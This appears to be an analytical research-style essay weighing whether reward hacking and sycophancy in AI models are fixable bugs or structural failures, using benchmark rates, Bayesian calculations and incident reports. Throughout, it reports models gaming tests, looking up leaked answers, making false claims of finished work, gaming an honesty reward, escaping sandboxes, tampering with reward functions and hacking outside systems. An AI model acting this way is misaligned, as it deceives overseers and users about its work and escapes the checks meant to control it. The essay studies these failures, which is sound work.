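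Researchers could reduce the problem by looking for cases that differ in the suspected cause. An agent trained without automatically graded rewards, at a company under the same commercial pressure, would be more informative than six more agents trained with them. If it gamed its tests as often as the others, a defect in that training method could not explain the failure. DeepSeek-V3 is the closest case, and its low rate favours the shared-method explanation. But V3 still gamed its tests occasionally, and its rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% when honest work became harder.

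### Common cause or developers' choices

One argument for a common cause is that the failure appears at every company in CheatBench. Even Opus 5.5, which never cheated in half of the ten categories, opened the planted proof archives 62% of the time. Newer models from OpenAI and Google also seem to have moved in the same direction. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro discovered fewer of the planted clues than the two companies' more recent models, and acted on fewer of the clues they did discover.

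One argument that developers' choices matter more than the shared method is that cheating rates vary so much. If the shared method determined how often a model cheats, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash wouldn't be 62 points apart on Gray Swan's scenarios. The companies' order also changes between tests. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest rate of the 13 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest. On Gray Swan's later scenarios, OpenAI had the lowest rate and Google's newer Flash model had the highest. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't comparable, but it is hard to see how a method both companies use could reverse their order.

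Anthropic's record has exceptions too. VentureBeat reported that the startup Datacurve had found Claude Opus exploiting a benchmark loophole in an evaluation that ranked GPT-5.5 first. Rates on CheatBench also varied within companies, from 11% for Opus 5.5 to 46% for Fable 5.1 at one, and from 47% for Astra to 72% for GPT-6 Sol at another.

These positions are compatible. A shared method could give every model a tendency to cheat, and each developer's other choices could determine how much of that tendency survives. OpenAI says Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol because of changes throughout its training, from the mix of data in the first stage to the grading in reinforcement learning. If that is right, a company can keep the method and still remove much of the failure. The disagreement is then about whether the improvement will last and whether it will spread.

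Testing models on unfamiliar tasks would show whether a lower cheating rate lasts. A company can lower its rate by making its models more honest in general or by training them out of the kinds of cheating it knows about. The second approach would produce low rates on familiar tasks and much higher rates elsewhere. Astra's CheatBench scores look more like this second pattern. Astra never looked for existing fixes in the software tasks, which resemble well-known benchmarks, but it cheated every time in the timed arithmetic interviews, where the rules forbade code. However, a general reminder brought its rate close to zero in nearly all the categories, including ones that OpenAI is unlikely to have trained on specifically.

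A fair test would use new scenarios, written after the models were trained, with no reminders. Testers should also say beforehand what they would accept. If Astra stayed below 5% while Gemini stayed above 50%, developers' choices would explain most of the difference in a lasting way. If Astra rose to 30% or 40%, its low rate on Gray Swan's scenarios would say more about those scenarios than about the model. (The models' suspicion of being tested may be a smaller problem than it seems. In CheatBench, agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes where they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62.3% of the others.)

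The scenarios would have to stay private. Once customers compare companies by hack rate, the rate becomes a target, and companies can train on scenarios like the published ones. A low rate on the same public benchmark a year from now will therefore be weaker evidence of honesty than one was in December 2026.

Whether the improvement spreads depends on what companies gain or lose by adopting it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica. Some evidence suggests that companies could join such a race without giving up much performance. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, the two models that never used an exploit completed 86.2% and 88.5% of their tasks, about the same as o3's 87.9%. But Thaman's grader recomputed the answers, so it caught invented results, though it still counted a correct answer copied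 from an accessible file as a success. On a public leaderboard with leaked answers, cheating can raise scores much more. Opus 4.8 lost 14 points in Cursor's audit when it could no longer look up the fixes, and a company that trained its model not to look them up would lose those points while its competitors kept theirs.

If Google and xAI adopt methods like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and their models' cheating rates fall and stay down on new tasks, the failure will look like a defect in shared methods that some companies fixed first. If they could adopt those methods but don't because models that cheat score or sell better, that would support the view that the failure is structural. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company is unwilling to make the changes or doesn't know how, since OpenAI's description of its own changes is far too general for a competitor to copy.

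Google leads on a different safety measure, resistance to prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that the model reads. Its new Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates of any models on Gray Swan's prompt injection test, 2.3% and 2.5%. Customers will complain if their agent obeys an attacker, but they may never find out that it gamed a test. If Google's next models are still among the best at resisting prompt injection and among the worst at avoiding reward hacking, a lack of customer pressure will be a more convincing explanation than a lack of technical ability.

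## Combine the four results into a verdict

None of the four tests is decisive alone. Test-gaming has come back after patches and has appeared at every company in the CheatBench comparison, but both results are almost as likely under a shared-method defect as under a structural dynamic. It is better to estimate how probable each result is under each hypothesis, then multiply the probabilities for each hypothesis. Counting the positive results is less useful because it gives a weak test the same weight as a strong one.

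The results so far for the two cases are:

| Test | Test-gaming by coding agents | Flattery by chat assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a fix | Positive for classes of exploit, though nearly all the fixes were patches | Unclear; the 2025 rollback restored another flattering version |
| Gain from keeping the proxy | Negative where customers can check the work | Positive |
| Falling detectability | Unclear | Unclear |
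| Spread across firms | Positive | Positive |

The negative result for coding needs a qualification. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* agrees that AI companies have a strong incentive to fix many kinds of reward hacking, but warns that some of their researchers may settle for quick fixes. Developers also buy training tasks from outside vendors, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a pseudonymous poster who says that what developers ask for and buy gives those vendors bad incentives. This is hearsay, but it is worth checking because a vendor can profit from a weak test that the developer would rather fix.

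The two failures need separate calculations, although they may be partly related. Phan and colleagues scored the same nine models on both. All nine moved their probability estimates towards the user's view, by 9% to 35% of the room available on the scale. The three that most often looked for an existing fix in the software tasks moved by 16%, 20% and 35%, while five of the other six moved by 12% or less. A company that trains its models carefully may do better on both, so a positive result in one case isn't independent support for the other. But nine models is a small sample, and Grok 4.7, which cheated most overall, moved by only 11%.

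### The calculation

The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration. Each is the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis at the top of its column is true.

| | Local bug | Shared-method defect | Structural dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return after a fix | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Spread across firms | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Gain from keeping the proxy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

For a shared-method defect, the failure has only a 0.5 chance of returning after a fix, because some fixes change the method, which would end it. The chance of a negative result is one minus the figure shown.

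Suppose the three hypotheses start with equal odds. For test-gaming, return and spread are positive and gain is negative, so the products are:

- local bug: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.014
- shared-method defect: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.210
- structural dynamic: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.126

The three values add up to 0.35. Dividing each by that total gives 4% for a local bug, 60% for a shared-method defect and 36% for a structural dynamic.

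If all three results are positive, the products are 0.006, 0.090 and 0.294, and the probabilities become about 2%, 23% and 75%. Flattery comes close to this pattern, but it is unclear whether it returns after a fix. Leaving that test out lowers the probability of the structural dynamic from 75% to 67%, which doesn't change the ranking.

The 36% and the 75% differ only in the incentive result, so the incentive test is the main way to tell a shared-method defect from a structural dynamic. Spread can't separate them here, because its probability is 0.6 under both, and a return favours the structural dynamic by only 7 to 5. A gain from keeping the proxy favours the structural dynamic by 7 to 3, and no gain favours the shared-method defect by the same ratio.

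Unfortunately, gain is also the weakest of the four tests. Good measures can be profitable too, so 0.3 may be too low for the first two hypotheses. With 0.5, three positive results give the structural dynamic 65%, and the test-gaming pattern gives 52% for a shared-method defect and 44% for a structural dynamic, which is nearly even. Looking for evidence about incentives, such as what managers knew when they approved a launch, is therefore a better use of limited time than running a few more benchmarks showing that every model cheats sometimes, which would change very little.

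The answer also depends on how the shared method is defined. Rogero describes models trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. They relied partly on recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and performed much worse on unfamiliar scans. If the suspected method is reinforcement learning with automatic graders, this case shows that replacing that method wouldn't end all proxy failures, because these models failed without it. If the method is defined as "training on any proxy", no available change of method could end the failure, and the shared-method hypothesis becomes the same as the structural one. So the method has to be specific enough for a company to replace, and one should name it before calculating.

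### When two results have one cause

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the results are independent within each hypothesis. For example, if we already knew the failure was a local bug, learning that it had returned shouldn't change how likely we think it is to appear at other companies.

That is doubtful for coding agents, because one training method may explain both results. Suppose several companies' training tasks leak their answers through git history, as Xiaomi's and Alibaba's did. The failure would return at one company because its new tasks leak too, and it would appear at the others because their tasks are similar. Treating the return and the spread as separate evidence would then count the same cause twice.

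A shared benchmark can have the same effect. *Every Model Cheats* describes how UC Berkeley researchers built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report a pass. If models from many companies exploit a flaw like that, the results are partly due to the benchmark.

The cautious correction is to drop spread from the calculation. For test-gaming, this raises the probability of a local bug from 4% to 20%, with 50% for a shared-method defect and 30% for a structural dynamic. The ratio between the last two is unchanged. The local bug's earlier probability was so low because the calculation treated the failure at each company as a separate accident, and it is very unlikely that so many accidents would produce the same failure.

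Dropping spread probably goes too far, since the companies differ in their data and training. A compromise is to estimate the chance of spread given that the failure has already returned. If that chance is 0.4 for a local bug instead of 0.1, and stays at 0.6 for the others, the result is 14%, 54% and 32%. The whole range is worth reporting because nobody knows how closely the companies' failures are connected.

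### Leaving out an unclear result

The detectability test has no clear result in either case, so it does not belong in the calculation. NIST warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. Guessing a result would add no evidence but could change the verdict.

Suppose that a falling detection rate has a probability of 0.2 under a local bug, 0.4 under a shared-method defect and 0.7 under a structural dynamic (these numbers are also invented). In the test-gaming case, guessing that detection is getting worse raises the probability of a structural dynamic from 36% to 50%, just ahead of the shared-method defect. Guessing that it isn't getting worse lowers that probability to 22%, so the verdict depends mostly on the guess.

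With these figures, the two answers happen to be equally likely, so we can take the plain average of 50% and 22%, which is 36%, the same as the result without the test. The average of the probabilities after each possible test result, weighted by how likely that result is, always equals the probability before the test. Leaving out an unclear result therefore keeps the probability at 36%, while counting it as negative would change it.

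An exception is when a company withholds figures it has measured. If it refused to publish its detection rates on two successive models, for example, one might reasonably suspect that they were bad. But most of the missing figures discussed so far may never have been measured.

### What a wrong verdict costs

A redesign takes a lot of time even when it is necessary. *Anthropic's Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, by spring 2026, the company was producing training environments, the tasks and graders its models practise on, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for roughly a month, rebuilt the system and flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacks and broken tasks. It paused the riskier environments again for several weeks in the summer, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer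 systems during security tests. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports. If the only problem in either case had been one leaky task, most of that time would have been wasted.

Patching takes much less work at first. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, though some still slip through. Training can then reward those hacks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward.

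Anthropic tested how bad this could get by training a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The result is closer to an upper limit than an estimate, since every environment was flawed. But it suggests that patching too long can do more harm than inflating a few test scores.

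A rough calculation can compare the two mistakes. Let R be the cost of a redesign, and let H be the harm that continues if engineers only patch a failure that isn't a local bug. Treat the patch itself as free. Assume that a redesign ends a shared-method defect but only halves the harm from a structural dynamic, because the new measure will fail too. With the test-gaming figures of 60% and 36%, the redesign prevents an average of

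0.60 × H + 0.36 × H/2 = 0.78H

so it is worth doing if H is more than about 1.3 times R. Leaving out spread raises the threshold to about 1.5. Even the double-counting error, then, makes only a modest difference to this decision.

With all three results positive, the threshold is about 1.6. So stronger evidence for a structural dynamic makes a single redesign a worse investment, because replacing the measure once doesn't remove what keeps spoiling it. The money might do more good spent on permanent checking, or on changing what the company gains from the measure.

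H also depends on whose harm is counted. If users bear nine tenths of the harm from flattery and the company bears one tenth, the redesign is worthwhile for the company only when the total harm is at least about 16 times the cost. For society as a whole, the threshold is 1.6 times. A company can therefore agree with every probability in the calculation and still choose the patch.

The choice needn't be final if engineers can return to an earlier version of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers. It went back to a version saved before the model had learned the habit and changed the environments. As the structural reading predicts, a measure meant to improve honesty had created a new way to score well, but early detection limited the loss to three days of training. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic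 didn't detect the tendency to reward hack until late in training. Engineers who aren't sure of the verdict can reasonably patch first if they keep saved versions and decide beforehand what result would make them redesign.

### Steps worth taking under either verdict

Some checks are useful whichever hypothesis is true, because they confirm a good fix and expose a bad one. Of these, hidden tests take the least effort. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied users who supervise a coding agent mainly by asking it to raise a published score. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the labels in the evaluation file. A private evaluation can expose this kind of exploit. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld found that hidden tests add little on short programming problems, so they are mainly worth using on larger projects. If engineers use the results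 for training or model selection, the hidden tests will become another proxy.

Rerunning an old benchmark without giving the model access to the answers takes little extra effort. When Cursor did this with SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8's score dropped from 91.2% to 82.0%.

Retesting at higher difficulty matters because failures can be concentrated in a small part of the work. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents discussed their tasks on a messaging board, and Fortune reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. A retest that used only the easier tasks would have left out nearly all the tasks they discussed. Anthropic has since expanded its pre-release tests with a security exercise that has no legitimate solution, to see whether a model stops or looks for a solution that breaks the rules.

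Outside audits are useful partly because companies misread their own evidence. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms. It also acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits had missed the misalignment behind the summer's incidents. An outside auditor could make the same mistakes, but has less reason to want the environment back in use quickly.

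The pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that such audits are possible. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and the pilot assessed the risks from agents that the companies use internally. METR also stated whether the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions, and other auditors could do the same. Audits take time, though, and AISI says that cheating by models adds to the checking it has to do and significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that allows an auditor only a few days before a launch may get an unreliable result.

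For chat assistants, a hidden test could compare the assistant's advice on a user's quarrel with the judgement of readers who have no stake in it. A harder version would use long conversations, where GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up gradually. Auditors would need data on what happened to users over several months, since ratings collected just after a conversation favour flattering answers.

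## Set out what each side would have to concede

Few people hold either reading in its pure form, and several of the best-known claims on each side can be true together. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2026, accepts that making tests harder to exploit reduces reward hacking and that inoculation prompting helps too. But he says researchers don't yet have a remedy that would keep working as AI systems quickly became more capable, because a more capable model has more ways to cheat on hard tasks. He also expects hacking to become more common as agents outgrow the programs and people that check their work.

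Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, calls it the best-aligned model the company had released. That doesn't contradict MIRI, since a model can behave better than its predecessors even if every known fix will become less effective as models become more capable. To disagree with MIRI, a developer would have to claim that the improvement will last in a more capable model doing harder work.

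Greenblatt's position is between them. In his essay for Redwood Research, he calls current models "pretty misaligned" in a mundane sense, because they try to appear to have done well. He calls this apparent-success-seeking, and doesn't think it involves coherent hidden goals or deliberate sabotage. He mainly suspects the way companies grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, which puts him closest to the shared-method reading. But he isn't sure how much of the behaviour would remain if companies perfected the incentives in their current training environments, which is roughly the question that separates a shared-method defect from a structural dynamic.

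Christiano, whose 2019 post started the structural argument, is fairly hopeful about research on reward hacking. He argued in 2022 that researchers can almost certainly study it in the laboratory before it becomes dangerous, and clearly measure whether a remedy works. He also expected those measurements to be informative about more dangerous systems, provided researchers choose remedies with no particular reason to break just when failure becomes catastrophic. The main objection is that a remedy may stop working once models have tools, notes of their own and an internet connection.

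### Six conditions

Each side can say in advance which results would make it give something up.

| Result | Who concedes | What they concede |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the same class return after several targeted fixes | Local-bug side | The fixes missed the cause, and one more patch of the same kind will probably miss it too |
| A claim of repair rests on familiar tasks | Local-bug side | The repair is unproven, though it may be real |
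| A company keeps a harmful proxy because it pays | Local-bug side | Better engineering alone won't end the failure in that product |
| Low rates hold on new and harder tasks | Structural side | Developers can end this family of failures and go on optimising |
| Companies give up proxies that still pay | Structural side | Profit doesn't protect a bad measure as reliably as the argument needs |
| Rates do not rise with capability | Structural side | Greater ability doesn't by itself make cheating more frequent |

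These concessions don't require either side to adopt the other's view. A defect in a shared method could produce either of the first two results, so someone who gives up the local-bug explanation doesn't have to accept the structural one. Someone who gives up the structural explanation for test-gaming can still hold it for sycophancy.

### What the local-bug side has to give up now

Current evidence meets the first condition for some classes of exploit. Alibaba's agents and OpenAI's models both found new routes after a patch. Greenblatt tried a series of fixes for Opus 4.5, which kept stopping before it had finished large jobs. He told it to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often didn't. An exit checklist helped a little. He then required a separate AI reviewer, and the model responded to the reviewer's complaints by citing time limits that didn't exist.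 Next he required the model to promise, before stopping, that it had completed the whole checklist, and sometimes the promise was plainly false. After several more patches the set-up mostly worked, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

Greenblatt was a user, though, and couldn't change how Anthropic trained the model. His experience suggests that one more instruction won't solve the problem, but the developer might still be able to solve it.

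Training on good values may not be enough either if the faulty reward remains. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested character training, which tries to give a model a stable set of values or rules, on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The original model and two character-trained versions went through reinforcement learning in coding environments they could hack. When they were then given separate coding tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, character training had not prevented reward hacking. The experiment used only one small model. It also didn't repair the environments, so it can't show what character training and that repair would do together.

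Many claims of repair also meet the second condition. Greenblatt gives several reasons to doubt that Mythos Preview is as much of an improvement as its system card suggests. Anthropic's comparison between models may be misleading, because misalignment shows up most on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and that limit changes from one model to the next. Anthropic also works to improve its models on the measures it has, so those measures will improve whether or not anything else does. Greenblatt guesses that Mythos Preview is somewhat better behaved on his kind of work, but could do worse things in the most extreme cases.

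One of his reasons is weaker than the others. He says that Mythos Preview, when clearly told not to cheat, hacks impossible tasks about 20% of the time, much like earlier models. But by the unofficial summary's figures, the rate on the coding tasks had nearly halved since Opus 4.6, and greater ability can't explain a fall on tasks nobody can solve. Anthropic can claim a real reduction there, but to claim a wider one it would need results from tasks it didn't choose.

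Sycophancy comes close to meeting the third condition, but OpenAI seems to have kept its flattering model in 2025 for its other abilities, not for the flattery. The condition would be fully met if a developer rejected an equally capable but less flattering model because fewer people came back to it. Nothing similar has come to light about test-gaming.

### What the structural side has to give up now

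The newest results partly meet the condition about low rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a reward hacking rate of 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, close to the 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, so these low rates are hard to attribute to practice on known questions. Google's newer models have also improved, from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. The Google models may differ in size and purpose as well as training, so the drop can't be credited to training alone. But low rates are evidently no longer confined to OpenAI and Anthropic.

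The tasks were new to the models but not especially hard. Gray Swan says the benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete "ordinary tasks". The evidence from Thaman, CheatBench and Gui is less favourable on harder tasks, although Gui didn't test the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The structural side doesn't have to concede yet, but it should say now what cheating rate, on which tasks, would be low enough, because it will be tempted to ask for still harder tasks later.

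No clear case meets the condition about profitable proxies. GPT-5 comes closest, but OpenAI was soon under pressure to win back the users who had liked the validation. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't qualify, because OpenAI gave up a product launch rather than a measure. A clear case would be a company that stopped training on thumbs-up ratings while that training was still raising usage, and didn't resume it when a competitor gained users.

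The structural side should concede the last condition now, at least for frequency. Rogero himself calls the results on capability mixed. Results from ImpossibleBench and SpecBench point in opposite directions, and AISI found no clear link. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the results a robust measure of its ability.

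In one study, optimising agents for a score didn't make them more prone to cheat on the tasks tested. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a procedure that repeatedly rewrites an agent's harness and selects new versions by a numeric grade, which could easily favour versions that cheat. The researchers measured cheating on a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics processors, and found a rate of 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version and 32% for one later still. They don't know which rewrites were responsible for the drop, and 32% is still a lot of cheating.

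MIRI's position depends on more than frequency, because Rogero also argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Suppose a new model cheats half as often as the old one, but each incident does three times as much damage. The expected damage is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as high. But anyone who makes this argument has to measure damage, because a list of alarming incidents doesn't show how common they are or whether the average damage per incident is rising.

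### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least stop being a main obstacle, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. If the second outcome counts as part of the first, that leaves about 25% for a great reduction short of elimination and 30% for neither.

He also set the conditions. The tasks must be as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, and about as hard to check. The agents must have as much autonomy, relative to what they can handle, as his did, and their work must be as far from the uses Anthropic mainly trains for.

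He expected different symptoms to change at different speeds. He was fairly confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason, but much less sure that they would stop overselling. He thought it very likely that similar misalignment would persist on tasks that are very hard to check. With less confidence, he expected it to persist on tasks that are quite hard to check, and in subtler versions even on fairly easy tasks.

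This is a good model for both sides, although some of the forecasts will be hard to score. "Greatly reduced" has no number attached. The behaviour could also drop off the list of main obstacles because something else got worse. The forecast that matters most for the structural reading, that the behaviour will persist on work that is very hard to check, has no percentage and will be the hardest to score. Greenblatt thinks developers will eventually need to test performance on such work, and that these tests will be difficult to build.

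The year ends in April 2027, so none of this is due yet. Gray Swan's low rates are encouraging, but they come from ordinary tasks, not long autonomous jobs at the limit of a model's ability. The results from the summer of 2026 were worse. Greenblatt had found that models were mostly honest when he asked them directly whether they had finished or cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in AISI's July tests would not admit to cheating. But those were hacking exercises. The evidence so far comes from tasks too different from Greenblatt's kind of work to justify moving his 70% much in either direction.

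Greenblatt or someone else could settle most of the dispute by choosing a set of long jobs now, with the same four conditions, and having experts review old and new models' work without knowing which model produced it. They would also need to define the terms, perhaps counting a fall of at least two thirds in serious overselling and cheating as "greatly reduced" and a final rate below 1% as "virtually eliminated". If the behaviour had virtually disappeared, the structural side would have to concede that this family of failures was not structural, at least on tasks that experts can check. If it had barely fallen after a year in which companies had strong commercial reasons to fix it, the local-bug side would have to give up most of its case.

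### From failed tests to lost control

Some people go further and conclude from persistent proxy failures that society will slowly lose control of its future. Christiano described one version of this in 2019. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a related argument that starts with institutions instead of training. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and some public consent. This dependence gives people influence even when nobody designed the institution to serve them. If AI takes over more of the work, institutions will need people less, and people may lose that influence gradually, without any AI system seizing power.

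Getting from coding agents that still game their tests to a loss of human control takes at least five more premises:

- Institutions hand important decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals.
- People lose the independent checks that would reveal the damage, such as audits, courts, elections and a free press.
- Companies and countries that hold back fall too far behind to keep doing so.
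- The separate failures push in roughly the same direction instead of cancelling out.
- By the time most people agree that something is wrong, they can no longer reverse it.

Each of these is open to dispute. AI could strengthen the independent checks, because it can track and analyse far more of an economy's activity than officials can now. Fuel meters similarly improved the measurement of car emissions, although regulators still didn't act quickly. Someone who defends the structural view can reply that a model that has learned to satisfy graders is a poor choice for doing the measuring.

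Competitive pressure may also be weaker than the argument requires. The largest technology companies have ample cash, and governments already regulate finance, health care and education to prevent much smaller harms. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their training for weeks in 2026. In 2022, Christiano had expected concern to cause longer delays, of three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one or two years in his typical bad scenario. The pauses show that a company can stop briefly, but not that it could stay stopped while its competitors continued.

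Another objection is that manipulating a regulator or hiding a failure for months takes broad reasoning and planning. An AI system capable of that might also be able to learn a vague goal, such as serving the public well, so its developers wouldn't have to rely on crude measures. If it resisted its developers, the danger would come from an agent with bad goals, which is a different worry. But the ability to understand a vague goal doesn't mean that training will instil it. As training progressed, OpenAI's o3 became more responsive to its beliefs about what the grader would reward.

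Coding benchmarks are even further from measuring whether failures across society would cancel out. Systems that maximise sales, votes and viewing time often work against one another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can instead reinforce one another's drift, for example when wealth that no longer depends on workers buys influence over the media and the law.

An invented calculation shows how little the verdict on models can contribute. Suppose each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If persistent test-gaming raised the chance of one premise to 90%, the total would rise to about 22%. (Breaking an argument into steps can make it look too weak, since it leaves out other routes to the same outcome.)

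Greenblatt describes a shorter route in which the verdict matters more. He expects AI companies to hand over most of their safety research to AI systems, possibly in a hurry. He fears what he calls "Slopolis", in which very capable systems do poor work that looks good in fields where quality is hard to judge. Flawed safety research could then let a more dangerous system through. At the start of 2025 he had thought it more likely that systems would cheat blatantly, in ways people could easily detect afterwards but would struggle to eliminate. This route still depends on its own assumptions, chiefly that companies will rely on AI for safety research before they can judge its quality.

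Greenblatt also sees a more direct danger in training models on customers' real work. A model might learn to hide its shortcuts for longer and longer periods, and eventually to tamper with the code that trains it. He says this account has many complications and caveats.

Neither side's conclusion about models settles whether these premises are true. Even if developers eliminated reward hacking, companies could still replace their workers with reliable AI systems, so the argument of Kulveit and colleagues would be unaffected. Courts, elections and audits might also keep the damage small even if coding agents kept gaming their tests for another ten years.
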